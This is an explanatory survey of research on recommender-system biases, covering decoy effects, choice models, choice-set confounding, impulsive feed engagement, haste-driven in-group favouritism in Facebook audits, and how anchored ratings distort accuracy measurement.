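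The attraction effect still occurs under some conditions. Castillo reproduced it in a laboratory experiment with gambles, using higher incentives and stricter controls than usual, though it was smaller than in earlier work. The effect can't strictly depend on numbers either, because animals show it and people show a weaker form of it when they judge the size of geometric shapes, as Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) point out in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*.

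This suggests that decoys should matter little in a row of film posters and more on a shopping site that lists prices, ratings and delivery times. They should have almost ideal conditions on a flight-comparison site, where travellers mostly compare prices and durations. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on one such site in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*. The site normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest itinerary above its full list of results. For some users it also recommended a third itinerary, which was worse than one of these two but not worse than the other. For instance, a third itinerary that took longer than the cheapest one and cost at least as much was a decoy for the cheapest.

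Across 146,851 searches, the decoy had no detectable effect. About 17 percent of users selected a flight whether or not they saw a decoy. When either recommended flight could be the target and the site picked one at random, users chose the target and the competitor equally often, about 2 percent of the time each. Judging by the reported test statistics, the experiment could have missed an advantage for the target of up to about a fifth, but not one as large as in the invented example, where users chose A 71 percent more often than B.

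Rafai and colleagues also compared targets with competitors in twelve subgroups. The target had a significant advantage only among people searching more than four weeks before departure, and one significant result in twelve comparisons could easily be due to chance.

The experimenters could only highlight flights that already existed, so users in the other group could have found the same decoys further down the page. A flight that is worse on price and duration may leave at a better time. Both would weaken the effect compared with a laboratory study, but the same conditions apply to most recommenders, which usually select from existing products.

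Kato and colleagues report a positive but hard-to-interpret result from a Japanese subscription platform. The platform emailed 7,584 randomly chosen creators suggesting they add a decoy plan, and did not email another 994. Only 4.4 percent of the emailed creators added one, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. Sales rose detectably only among creators whose earlier sales were in the middle half of the range.

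The paper reports an increase of about 5.7 percent, but the underlying estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which would multiply sales by more than 300. The method attributes the whole difference in sales between the two groups to the few creators who added a plan because of the email, so a modest chance difference can produce an enormous estimate. The gain also came from extra supporters, with no detectable rise in what each one paid, whereas an attraction effect should mainly move people from the cheap plan to the target.

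### When a decoy hurts the target

A poor option can also make people doubt the list it appears in. Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023), in *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, tested this with 632 people who first rated at least 20 films. They then saw lists of five recommended films, with or without a decoy, under a note explaining how the system had chosen the films. Personalised lists used the participant's own ratings, and the others used films' average ratings.

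In the non-personalised lists, the decoy increased demand for the target, as in the traditional studies. In the personalised lists, it reduced demand for the target and made people more likely to choose nothing. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of confidence in the system. People seem to tolerate a weak film in a list of popular titles, but to take one in a list supposedly made for them as a sign that the recommender has misunderstood their taste.

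This makes the bias harder to correct. A recommender that learned from both kinds of list would overrate the target in one and underrate it in the other, even if both lists contained the same five films. Subtracting a fixed amount to account for the decoy would reduce the overestimate but make the underestimate worse.

### Showing two options at a time

One possible remedy is to show fewer options at once. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, proposes that platforms show two options at a time and pair the one the user picks with the next option. Das supports the proposal with a mathematical model but has not yet tested it on people.

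In the main example, a consumer likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. Das assumes that when all three appear together, the consumer overlooks coffee 40 percent of the time and so chooses it 60 percent of the time. In any pair that includes coffee, Das assumes the consumer overlooks it only 10 percent of the time. The consumer then chooses coffee over tea 90 percent of the time and over juice 90 percent of the time, and so ends up with coffee after both comparisons 81 percent of the time.

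The result depends entirely on how attentive people are assumed to be. Suppose they notice each option with probability *p*, however many are on the screen. They notice all three options in a single display with probability *p*³, but they notice everything in two pairs with the lower probability *p*⁴, because two pairs contain four items. Das shows that pairs do better only if attention improves enough when the screen shows fewer options. If people notice each of three options 70 percent of the time, they must notice each of two options more than 76 percent of the time. An improvement of that size is quite plausible, but it needs measuring.

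Showing the drinks in pairs also makes their order matter. The 81 percent figure applies when coffee is in the first pair and has to win twice. If coffee appears last, it has to win only once, and the consumer chooses it 90 percent of the time. With ten drinks and the same 0.9 chance in each round, a favourite shown in the first pair would win all nine rounds only 39 percent of the time. A long series of pairs would therefore replace one distortion with a new form of position bias.

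### Nested and mixed logit

A platform that keeps its usual layout can instead use a choice model that doesn't assume independence. The most common alternatives to the standard logit were designed to handle two options that are close substitutes, which is a different problem.

Suppose half of users choose a thriller and half choose a documentary. The platform then adds a second thriller that is almost identical to the first. Thriller fans split evenly between the two, so the shares become 25, 25 and 50 percent. A logit model trained on these choices would estimate the documentary's utility as ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than each thriller's, although users' tastes have not changed.

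Nested logit puts similar items into groups, called nests. In effect, the user first chooses a group and then an item within it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the items in a group are. For two equally good thrillers with a score of *u*, the group as a whole has the weight

2^λ × e^*u*

With λ = 1, two thrillers together get twice the weight of one, as in the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, the second thriller adds almost nothing, and the documentary keeps its half of the choices. With λ = 0.3, the two thrillers together get 55 percent of the choices.

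Mixed logit reaches a similar result by letting scores differ between users. Each user follows an ordinary logit model, but some have high scores for thrillers and others for documentaries. When the second thriller is added, it takes choices mostly from the first, because thriller fans want it most. The independence assumption then holds for each user but not for all users' choices combined.

Neither model can reproduce the decoy example. Both assume that each user attaches a value to every item, perhaps with some random variation, and picks the highest. Adding an option can then never raise another option's share, a property called regularity. The attraction effect violates regularity, as Rafai and colleagues note, and in this example A's share rose from 50 to 60 percent. If nested logit groups the decoy with A, the item the decoy most resembles, it even predicts the opposite effect, with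 the decoy taking its few choices mainly from A.

This would matter less if decoys usually changed the ratio between A and B without raising A's share. If A and B went from 50% each to 48% and 40%, with the decoy taking 12%, the independence assumption would fail but regularity would hold. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that context effects reliably changed the share of one option relative to another. Another meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of independence throughout, but violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. So a model that preserves regularity may be adequate for some decoys, but not for one that promotes the higher-quality option.

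### Learning the context effect

A more flexible approach lets the weight users give each attribute depend on the other items on the screen. In a logit model with context effects, for example, the weight on quality might depend on the average price and quality of the displayed items.

In the decoy example, suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on quality, and B is cheaper. Without the decoy, each point of quality is worth 0.5, so A's advantage is worth 1.0, which exactly offsets B's lower price. The decoy changes the averages, which raises the weight on each point of quality to 0.77. A's advantage grows to 1.54, which puts it 0.54 ahead of B and reproduces the 60 to 35 split. When the decoy is removed, the weight returns to 0.5 and the model correctly predicts a tie.

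This flexibility requires a lot of data. If the average of each attribute can affect the weight of every attribute, a model with 10 attributes has 100 context effects to estimate, and one that describes each item with 50 learned numbers has 2,500. The data must also include choices between A and B both with and without the decoy. If the decoy is always there, a true lead of 0.54 produces the same log as a decoy effect of 0.54.

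### A test on human choices

In early tests of choice-based recommenders, the simulated users followed the logit model exactly, so the model could hardly fail. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues, 2024) summarises a test on people. Each participant made 40 choices, each from a set of four educational courses drawn from a catalogue of 100. The researchers split the catalogue in half and picked five courses from one half for special treatment.

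They then built pairs of training datasets from the recorded choices. In one comparison, the five courses appeared as often as the others in one dataset and 3.2 times as often in the other. In another, they appeared beside popular courses in one dataset and unpopular courses in the other. A recommender that had learned only what people wanted should rank the five courses the same way whichever dataset it was trained on. The researchers checked the rankings on users whose choices from that half of the catalogue were left out of the training data.

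| Type of recommender | Error from showing courses too often | Error from the choice of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Treats unchosen courses as rejected, whether or not users saw them | Up to 17 places out of 50 | 8 to 10 places |
| Binary logit, which scores each displayed course separately | Almost none | Smaller, but still significant |
| Choice models that compare all the displayed courses | Almost none | Almost none |

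The figures in the first row exclude one method that showed little bias but ranked courses barely better than chance. Two methods designed to remove bias cut the error from displaying items too often by about a third, but did not noticeably reduce the error from competing options. A platform can therefore correct for how often it displays an item and still penalise the item for appearing beside strong competition. To avoid this, it must log the options people passed over as well as the one they chose.

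Krause and colleagues found no significant differences in bias or accuracy between richer choice models and the plain logit, and they suggest that the dataset may have been too small to show any. The study's design may also explain the result. The researchers assembled the sets of four courses by lottery, so few sets would have contained a clear decoy, and courses are harder to compare by numbers than flights are. The test shows that plain logit handles ordinary competition between options well, but it provides little evidence on whether a recommender that shows many near-duplicates and premium versions needs a richer model.

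Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) infer what users prefer and how they choose at the same time, so they don't have to pick a choice model in advance. In their experiments, the method recovered the choice model behind a dataset and was more resistant to exposure bias than existing models, which worked well only when users behaved as those models assumed. Such a method is most useful when choice sets vary for reasons unrelated to the users, which is usually not the case on a working platform.

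### When the recommender picks the choice set

A recommender shows people what it expects them to like, so users with different tastes see different options. Analysts who compare choices across these sets of options can mistake a difference in taste for an effect of the other options on the screen. This problem is called choice-set confounding.

In an invented example, 70 percent of 1,000 horror fans prefer film A to film B, compared with 30 percent of 1,000 other users. A third film, C, is a horror film that nobody chooses and that doesn't influence anyone's choice. The recommender predicts that horror fans will like C, so it shows C beside A and B to 900 of them and to only 100 of the others.

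| | C shown: chose A | C shown: chose B | C not shown: chose A | C not shown: chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 630 | 270 | 70 | 30 |
| Other users | 30 | 70 | 270 | 630 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 340 | 660 |

In the totals, A's share is 66 percent when C is present and 34 percent when it is absent. A model that allows for context effects but gives everyone the same taste would estimate a strong decoy effect of C on A. If the recommender had instead shown C mostly to people who preferred B, that could have hidden a real decoy effect.

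Giving each user their own scores for A and B corrects this if the model accounts for the tastes that determined which options people saw. If the recommender identified horror fans from their searches, and the new model has no record of those searches, it may still attribute part of the difference in taste to C. Users add to the problem when they sort or filter the list themselves. For example, someone who sorts hotels by price sees cheap hotels because they already wanted one.

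Inverse propensity scoring can also correct this by dividing each choice by the probability that the user saw that whole set of options. Horror fans saw the set with C with probability 0.9, so each of their choices from it counts as 1/0.9. Other users saw it with probability 0.1, so each of their choices counts as 10. The horror fans' 630 and 270 choices become 700 and 300, the other users' 30 and 70 become 300 and 700, and A and B each total 1,000. The same weighting also makes A and B equal when C is absent, so the false decoy effect disappears.

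Sellers can cause the same confusion. Before their experiment, Kato and colleagues compared creators who added a decoy plan with creators who did not. New subscribers in the two groups were about equally likely to choose the target plan before the decoys were added. Afterwards, a decoy multiplied the odds of choosing the target by 1.71 for a subscriber with no other recorded purchases that month, but by only 1.17 for one with a single purchase. The similar starting point makes the comparison more credible, but creators who added a plan may also have improved the rewards in their existing ones, which would attract subscribers to the target without any decoy effect.

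As with ranks, weighting fails if the recommender never shows some users a particular set of options. Such gaps are likely, since a catalogue of 100 items contains 3.9 million sets of four. A platform can fill the gaps that matter most by occasionally adding or removing one option at random and comparing how people choose among the others with and without it.

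## Impulsive and hurried choices

People don't always choose the same way, even when they see the same screen. Someone opens a video app before bed, planning to watch for ten minutes, and is still watching an hour later. Someone else is in a hurry and picks whichever film catches their eye. The log records these choices the same way as careful ones.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turned their example of the party guest and the potato chips into a mathematical model of a feed, in which items such as videos arrive one after another. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The current item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If it does appeal, the user goes straight on to the next item; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

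The reflective self values items at *v* each on average until it has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Every item also takes time, and *W* is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more, so the user stays regardless of what the impulsive self does. The user sees the first item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*), and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*.

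In the second phase, the reflective self wants to leave, but it only gets the chance when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each costs *W* and gives nothing in return. Adding the two phases gives

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

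expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more moreish.

| *p* | Session length (items) | Net value to the user |
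|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0 (8 if the user came) | 0 (−0.5 if the user came) |

The five wanted items are worth 7.5 in total, and each item viewed subtracts 1, so the net value is 7.5 minus the session length. At *p* = 0.714, sessions average 7.5 items and the net value is zero, so the user quits if *p* rises any further. A platform that made its feed steadily more moreish would therefore see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

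Users make the sudden exit only if they foresee how long they will stay. A user who believed *p* was 0.5 when it was really 0.75 would keep coming back and lose half a point on every visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also openly assume that only the reflective self's preferences count, and they treat the impulsive self as an obstacle to what the person actually wants. Someone who thinks idle scrolling has some worth would get different numbers. If each item in the second phase were worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the net value at *p* = 0.7 would be 1.33, and the user wouldn't quit until *p* reached 0.83.

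### When longer sessions do mean more value

Platforms can't set *p*, *q* and *v* directly. They choose content by features they can observe, such as topic or length, and each choice produces some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. They compare it to recipes for salad and junk food, which offer different combinations of nourishment and moreishness.

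Each of four hypothetical changes to a feed with no moreishness lengthens the average session from five items to six.

| Change | *p* | *q* | *v* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (five items) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Content is more moreish | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Content is more moreish and more enjoyable | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
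| Content is padded out | 0 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A platform that measured only session length would count all four as equally successful. The padded feed shows that more engagement can be bad even for users who have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. They also prove that if the feed with the longest sessions differs from the best feed for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with items of lower value.

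More moreish content can also benefit the user, as the fourth change shows. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. Session length and net value then both rise until *p* is about 0.55, where the user watches 6.2 items for a net value of 4.0. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but net value falls, reaching zero at nearly 12 items.

Raising engagement is a safe goal if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for the most a user could lose in that case. If *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* stays within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best feed offers five items and a net value of 2.5, the feed with the longest sessions could give the user up to 0.67 less than the best feed. That is more than a quarter of the best feed's value, so the conditions have to be strict for the guarantee to be useful.

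### Detecting moreishness

Several ways to estimate *p* follow from the model. The most direct is to compare how long people meant to stay with how long they stayed. The average overrun is *p*/(1 − *p*) items, so an average overrun of one item implies that *p* is 0.5.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports data from 1,445 social media sessions on phones. Regret correlated at 0.48 with the gap between intended and actual time, but at only 0.20 with session length. This fits the model, because a long session is harmless if the user wanted one. However, users judged the gap themselves, and a person in a bad mood may report both more regret and a larger overrun. Regret also had only a weak negative correlation (−0.18) with how meaningful the session was. People can evidently find a session worthwhile and still regret some of it, as they would if the first phase was good and the second was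 wasted.

YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret scores (3.80 and 3.61), and LinkedIn had the lowest (1.70). *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, compared activities instead of apps. People most regretted viewing recommended posts and reading comments, followed by viewing posts from accounts they subscribed to, and they regretted searching and communicating less. This doesn't prove that recommenders cause the regret, because people may turn to recommended posts when they are bored and would regret whatever they did next.

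A platform could also ask users after each session how worthwhile it was and check whether long sessions score better than short ones, but this comparison can be misleading. With *p* = 0.7 in the running example, a 5-item session has an average net value of −0.1 and a 20-item session has one of 1.7, because the long sessions are mostly those in which the reflective self wanted to watch a lot. Yet cutting *p* to zero would shorten the average session and raise its value from 0.17 to 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a fall in value as sessions get longer is a clearer sign of trouble. This pattern eventually appears whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

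The number of visitors is another clue, because some users' time is worth more than others'. In the example, the feed attracts everyone whose time is worth less than 1.25 per item when *p* is 0.5, but only those whose time is worth less than 1.02 when *p* is 0.7. So if a change makes sessions longer but fewer people open the app, the extra time is probably unwanted.

### Breaks, autoplay and menus

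An app's design can change *p* even when the content stays the same. Autoplay raises it by starting the next video before the reflective self can step in. Break reminders lower it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item that has little appeal to either self and does not reduce the user's wish for more content. They show that a feed of mixed items behaves like one with the average *p*, *q* and *v* of those items.

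Suppose one item in ten is a break with *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1. In the feed with *p* = 0.7, the breaks cut the average number of videos from 7.3 to 6.5 and raise the net value from 0.17 to 0.24. In the feed with *p* = 0.5, they lower the net value from 1.5 to 1.1, because they mostly interrupt people who are glad to be there. This calculation is unfavourable to breaks because it assumes that each takes as long as a video, but it still suggests that the same reminder could help on one app and annoy people on another. *Can't Stop* (2026) similarly examines how the effectiveness of interventions that gradually make endless scrolling harder depends on the situation and the user.

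Some apps let the user pick the next item from several previews. If each preview has a 20 percent chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does rises to 67 percent with five previews and 89 percent with ten. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so a menu of intermediate length is best for the user. In calculations by Kleinberg and colleagues, maximising engagement usually led to a longer menu than was best for the user. They also found a case where a longer menu was better for users and shortened their sessions, because fear of getting drawn in made them choosier.

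### Differences between people and over time

Two users of the same feed can have very different values of *p*. Much research on adults with ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control, has examined how short videos may harm their sleep and concentration. The 32 adults with ADHD interviewed for *I've Become More Myself* reported both benefits and challenges in how communities on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts had affected their understanding of themselves, their emotional wellbeing and their relationships.

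In the model, *p* and *v* may both be high for such a user. A platform that responded to their long sessions by withholding the videos could take away something they value. The interviews can't show how common this is, or whether people without ADHD would describe short videos differently.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model, unlike theories of addiction, also leaves out the possibility that watching changes what people enjoy later. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) adds this effect by keeping a running total of past watching. Each video contributes the logarithm of its watch time, so a video watched for 99 seconds counts twice as much as one watched for 9. A higher total makes the user more engaged up to a threshold. Beyond that, the user becomes tired, and more watching may have negative utility.

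However, this approach uses the recommender's own preference score as its measure of how much the user enjoys each video. That score comes from behaviour, so the approach can describe how watching leads to more watching, but it can't distinguish a user who loves the videos from one who can't stop.

### Choosing films in a hurry

In the two-selves model, impulse affects how long people keep watching, but haste can also affect which item they pick. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Automating Automaticity* using people's tendency to favour members of their own group.

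In their first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender, such as Meredith H. or Jamal F. The experimenters assigned the names at random, so they had no connection with the quality of the films. A reviewer counted as a member of the participant's own group if the two shared a race or gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, were told this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

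Unhurried participants chose films reviewed by a member of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, which they chose 17.8 percent of the time. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points. In the paper's regression table, the unhurried difference is only 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and hurrying increases it by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0. This is reasonable evidence that haste increased the favouritism, but the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points.

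Agan and colleagues then trained one model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried choices. Both models used facts about the film, the reviewer and the participant to predict choices, and both ranked the films for the same held-out participants. The model trained on hurried choices placed own-group films 2.7 slots above the others, compared with about 1 slot for the model trained on unhurried choices.

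They repeated the experiment with 753 white men, which made the participants' own group simpler to define. This time, the choices showed no significant favouritism. The difference was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, though the experiment could have missed a real difference of more than 2 points in either condition. The models trained on these choices still placed own-group films 1.9 and 3.3 slots higher, respectively.

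### Is it a bias to go by the name?

Agan and colleagues interpret the extra favouritism as something that participants did not consciously want. Their formula gives the probability of choosing a film from an out-group reviewer as

P(choose) = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*(1 − *b*))

where *u* is the participant's real preference and *b* is a bias that grows with haste. The formula has a flaw. People chose about 18 percent of the films, which corresponds to a *u* of about −1.5. Multiplying −1.5 by a number below 1 moves it closer to zero, so a *b* of 0.2 would raise the rate to 23 percent instead of lowering it. Subtracting a fixed amount from *u* would express the idea correctly, and the experimental results do not depend on the formula.

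It is less clear whether relying on the reviewer's name is a mistake. Tastes in film differ somewhat by race and gender, as Agan and colleagues mention, so a participant might reasonably expect to agree more with a reviewer from their own group. Agan and colleagues reply that, if so, the name should matter just as much when people have plenty of time. But people with more time can read the reviews, which tell them far more about the film than a name does. A sensible person would then rely less on the name, just as a confident user would give less weight to a displayed rating.

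Under either explanation, a recommender would wrongly learn from hurried users that people like films with certain names attached. With more time, the same users would have relied on the reviews.

### Why a model can show a bias more clearly than its data

The choices in the second experiment showed no detectable favouritism, yet the models trained on them did. One reason is that a ranking exaggerates small differences. Suppose a model ranks ten films that are identical in its data, except that five have own-group reviewers. If it predicts that people will choose those five 18.5 percent of the time and the others 18 percent, all five go to the top of the list. Their average rank is 3, compared with 8 for the others.

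Averaging also makes the difference easier to detect, because the model's predictions vary much less than real choices do. Each person's choice depends on many things the model has no record of, so the model can predict only the average choice for films and people with the same recorded features. Agan and colleagues simulated clicks on posts with a slight gap between own-group and out-group posts, and calculated how likely chance alone was to produce a gap as large as the one they observed. With 1,000 posts, this probability averaged 0.030 for the clicks and 0.002 for the predictions. With 50 posts, it averaged 0.42 and 0.09.

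The clearer result is not evidence of a bias in people, because a test on the predictions treats the model's learned gap as exact, even though the model estimated it from the same noisy clicks. In the simulation with 50 posts, the estimated gap would point in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Even if there were no true gap, the test on the predictions would find a "significant" one more often than not. The rankings would still affect the users who received them, but the bias would come from chance patterns in the training data.

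That may explain part of the result in the second experiment. Hurried participants favoured their own group slightly less than unhurried ones did, yet the model trained on their choices favoured it more. Agan and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so their standard errors don't show how much the result would vary with a different sample of participants. However, all four models in the two experiments favoured participants' own group, and both models trained on hurried choices did so more strongly, which is some evidence that chance was not the only cause.

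A model can also spread a bias from some users to others. If a tenth of users avoid films with certain names attached, and the model has no feature that identifies those users, it will rank those films slightly lower for everyone.

Agan and colleagues then used the model trained on hurried choices from the second experiment to rank films for 757 other white men, who also had to choose in a hurry. When the films appeared in random order, these men favoured own-group films by 0.8 points. When the model ranked the films, it put own-group films more than eight slots higher on average, and the gap in choices grew to 4.3 points. People usually start at the top of a list, so position bias probably caused most of the increase.

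### News Feed and People You May Know

To test this on a real platform, Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook recommenders. News Feed ranks posts, many of them from the user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought and effort into choosing friends than into responding to posts, on all nine measures. If hurried behaviour makes recommenders more biased, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

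The researchers interviewed 662 American users over Zoom while the users shared their screens. Users went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. The interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. In a similar exercise, 436 users rated how familiar they found each of the first 60 people suggested as friends.

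When users were equally keen to see two posts, News Feed placed the one by someone of their own race 1.19 slots higher on average. People You May Know showed no such gap, and the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 slots.

The poster's race gave an advantage of 1.19 slots in a list of 60. Raising a user's rating of a post by one standard deviation moved the post up by only 1.69 slots, so race mattered about 70 percent as much as a sizeable difference in how much the user wanted to see the post.

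Agan and colleagues repeated the audit in India with 200 users, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 slots higher. The difference in People You May Know was about a fifth of a slot, but with so few users the true advantage could have been as large as 0.84 slots. The Indian data therefore support the News Feed finding much better than they support a difference between the two recommenders.

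### What else could explain the Facebook results

These audits compare two existing products, so they can't isolate the effect of haste as the film experiments could. News Feed ranks people whom the user already knows, and a recommender that predicts likes and comments is likely to favour close friends. If users' closest friends tend to share their race, this alone could produce the gap. Agan and colleagues found that the gap remained after they excluded family members, but this didn't exclude close friends. People You May Know mostly suggests people with whom the user has not yet interacted on Facebook, so closeness is less likely to affect its suggestions.

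The ratings may also be inaccurate. Users rated posts from their own group and from other groups almost equally, so the conclusion that News Feed is biased depends on those ratings reflecting their real preferences. Someone who preferred posts by people of their own race might not admit it to an interviewer. But participants did not know what the study was about, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed that it concerned race, so widespread deliberate concealment is unlikely.

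Agan and colleagues add that any reluctance to admit a preference should have affected both recommenders. This argument is weaker, because the question about friend suggestions was whether the user knew the person, and few people would feel awkward about answering that truthfully. Because it asked about familiarity, the second audit also did not measure whether the suggestions matched what users wanted. The lack of a gap doesn't depend on the familiarity ratings, though, since own-group and out-group suggestions had practically the same average position even without adjusting for those ratings.

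The researchers also looked at the last ten posts that 104 of the users had each liked, reacted to or commented on. Of these, 59.9 percent came from the user's own group, compared with 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in News Feed and 44.7 percent of the posts that users most wanted to see. Agan and colleagues take this to suggest that users add their own bias to the recommender's. But own-group posts also made up 60.1 percent of all the posts in the American sample, nearly the same as their share of the interactions. The percentages come from different groups of users and may not be averaged in the same way, so this comparison shows little about how users behave.

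### Using slower behaviour to correct faster behaviour

Platforms record many kinds of behaviour, and some involve more thought than others. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults and found that how carefully people said they considered their actions varied widely between actions on the same platform. Recommenders often combine these signals without accounting for this difference. According to a *New York Times* report that Agan and colleagues cite, TikTok ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, predicted comments and predicted playing time.

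Agan and colleagues propose using the difference between a fast signal and a slow one to estimate the bias in both. In an invented example, own-group posts score 7 on both viewing time and comments, while out-group posts score 4 on viewing time and 6 on comments. If viewing time is three times as biased as commenting, the 2-point difference implies that bias lowers the out-group posts' viewing-time score by 3 points and their comment score by 1. Their true score is then 7, the same as for own-group posts. Agan and colleagues also suggest comparing behaviour with what users say they want.

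The method requires an estimate of how many times more biased one signal is than the other. If viewing time were only twice as biased, the same scores would imply that users actually preferred the out-group posts, with a true score of 8. Surveys can show that people put more thought into commenting than into watching, but they do not measure this ratio.

Signals can also conflict for reasons unrelated to haste. *CLEAR* (2026) studies Instagram Reels viewers who had declared at least one interest. Recommended videos that matched a declared interest received likes 11.55 percent of the time, compared with 9.90 percent for other recommendations. Viewers also used the app's controls to ask for more of them, rather than fewer, about twice as readily. Yet they spent 10 percent less time on the matching videos and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip them within three seconds.

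A recommender trained on likes would therefore show more of these videos, and one trained on viewing time might show fewer. Perhaps viewers impulsively linger on things they don't care much about. But the matching videos may also be shorter, or viewers who know a subject well may quickly see that a video has nothing new for them. If either is true, a correction that treated the whole difference as impulse would rank the videos too high.

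## What repeated training does with biased choices

A recommender trained on biased responses chooses what users see next, then trains on their responses to those recommendations. Some of its mistakes fade as new data arrive, but others last. Anchoring also makes mistakes look smaller than they are, which makes them harder for engineers to notice and therefore to fix.

### Why anchored ratings flatter accuracy scores

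Engineers usually test a rating predictor by comparing its predictions with the ratings that users later give. Suppose a viewer thinks a film deserves 3 stars but sees a prediction of 5. With the anchor strength of 0.35 from the joke study, the viewer reports 3.7. The measured error is then 1.3 stars instead of the true 2.

The anchoring formula, *r* = *u* + *a*(*p* − *u*), implies that

*p* − *r* = (1 − *a*)(*p* − *u*)

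so anchoring shrinks every measured error by the same proportion, and more data would not reveal the problem. A page redesign that made the displayed number more prominent, and so raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.35, would cut measured errors by 19 percent without improving a single prediction.

Old ratings also favour the recommender whose predictions users saw. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but rated it 3.7 after seeing the old model's prediction of 5. If engineers test a new model on that rating and it predicts 2, its measured error is 1.7 against the old model's 1.3, even though its real error is 1 star and the old model's is 2. A prediction of 4 would also be 1 star out, but its measured error would be only 0.3 because it is too high, like the old prediction.

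Adomavicius and colleagues list this distorted view of performance among the dangers of preference pollution. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) objects more broadly that accuracy on held-out data (responses kept out of training and used for testing) cannot capture the full effects of the feedback loop.

### How long an anchored error lasts

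A simple example shows how anchoring prolongs an error. Suppose everyone thinks a film deserves exactly 3 stars, all users have the same anchor strength, and ratings contain no noise. The site first displays a prediction of 5 stars, then shows each new user the mean of all ratings so far.

With *a* = 0.35, the first user gives 3.7. The second user sees that rating and gives 3.245, so the mean falls to about 3.47. After *n* ratings, the error in the mean is (*n* − 1 + *a*)/*n* times what it was one rating earlier.

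| Ratings so far | Error, no anchoring | Error, *a* = 0.35 | Error, *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Anchoring makes the error persist, because the early distorted ratings stay in the mean and also influence later users. Without anchoring, a single rating removes the error. Doubling the anchor strength from 0.35 to 0.7 makes the error after 100 ratings almost ten times as large.

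*Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error also keeps shrinking under much more general conditions. In the basic version of its model, each user either repeats an opinion drawn from the earlier ratings or gives their own. On average, this has the same effect as the anchoring formula. The mean rating converges to the true mean as long as users keep some minimum degree of independence. If everybody copied, a first rating of 1 star would be repeated forever, however good the product was. With enough independence, the mean still converges even if somebody adds a limited number of fake ratings.

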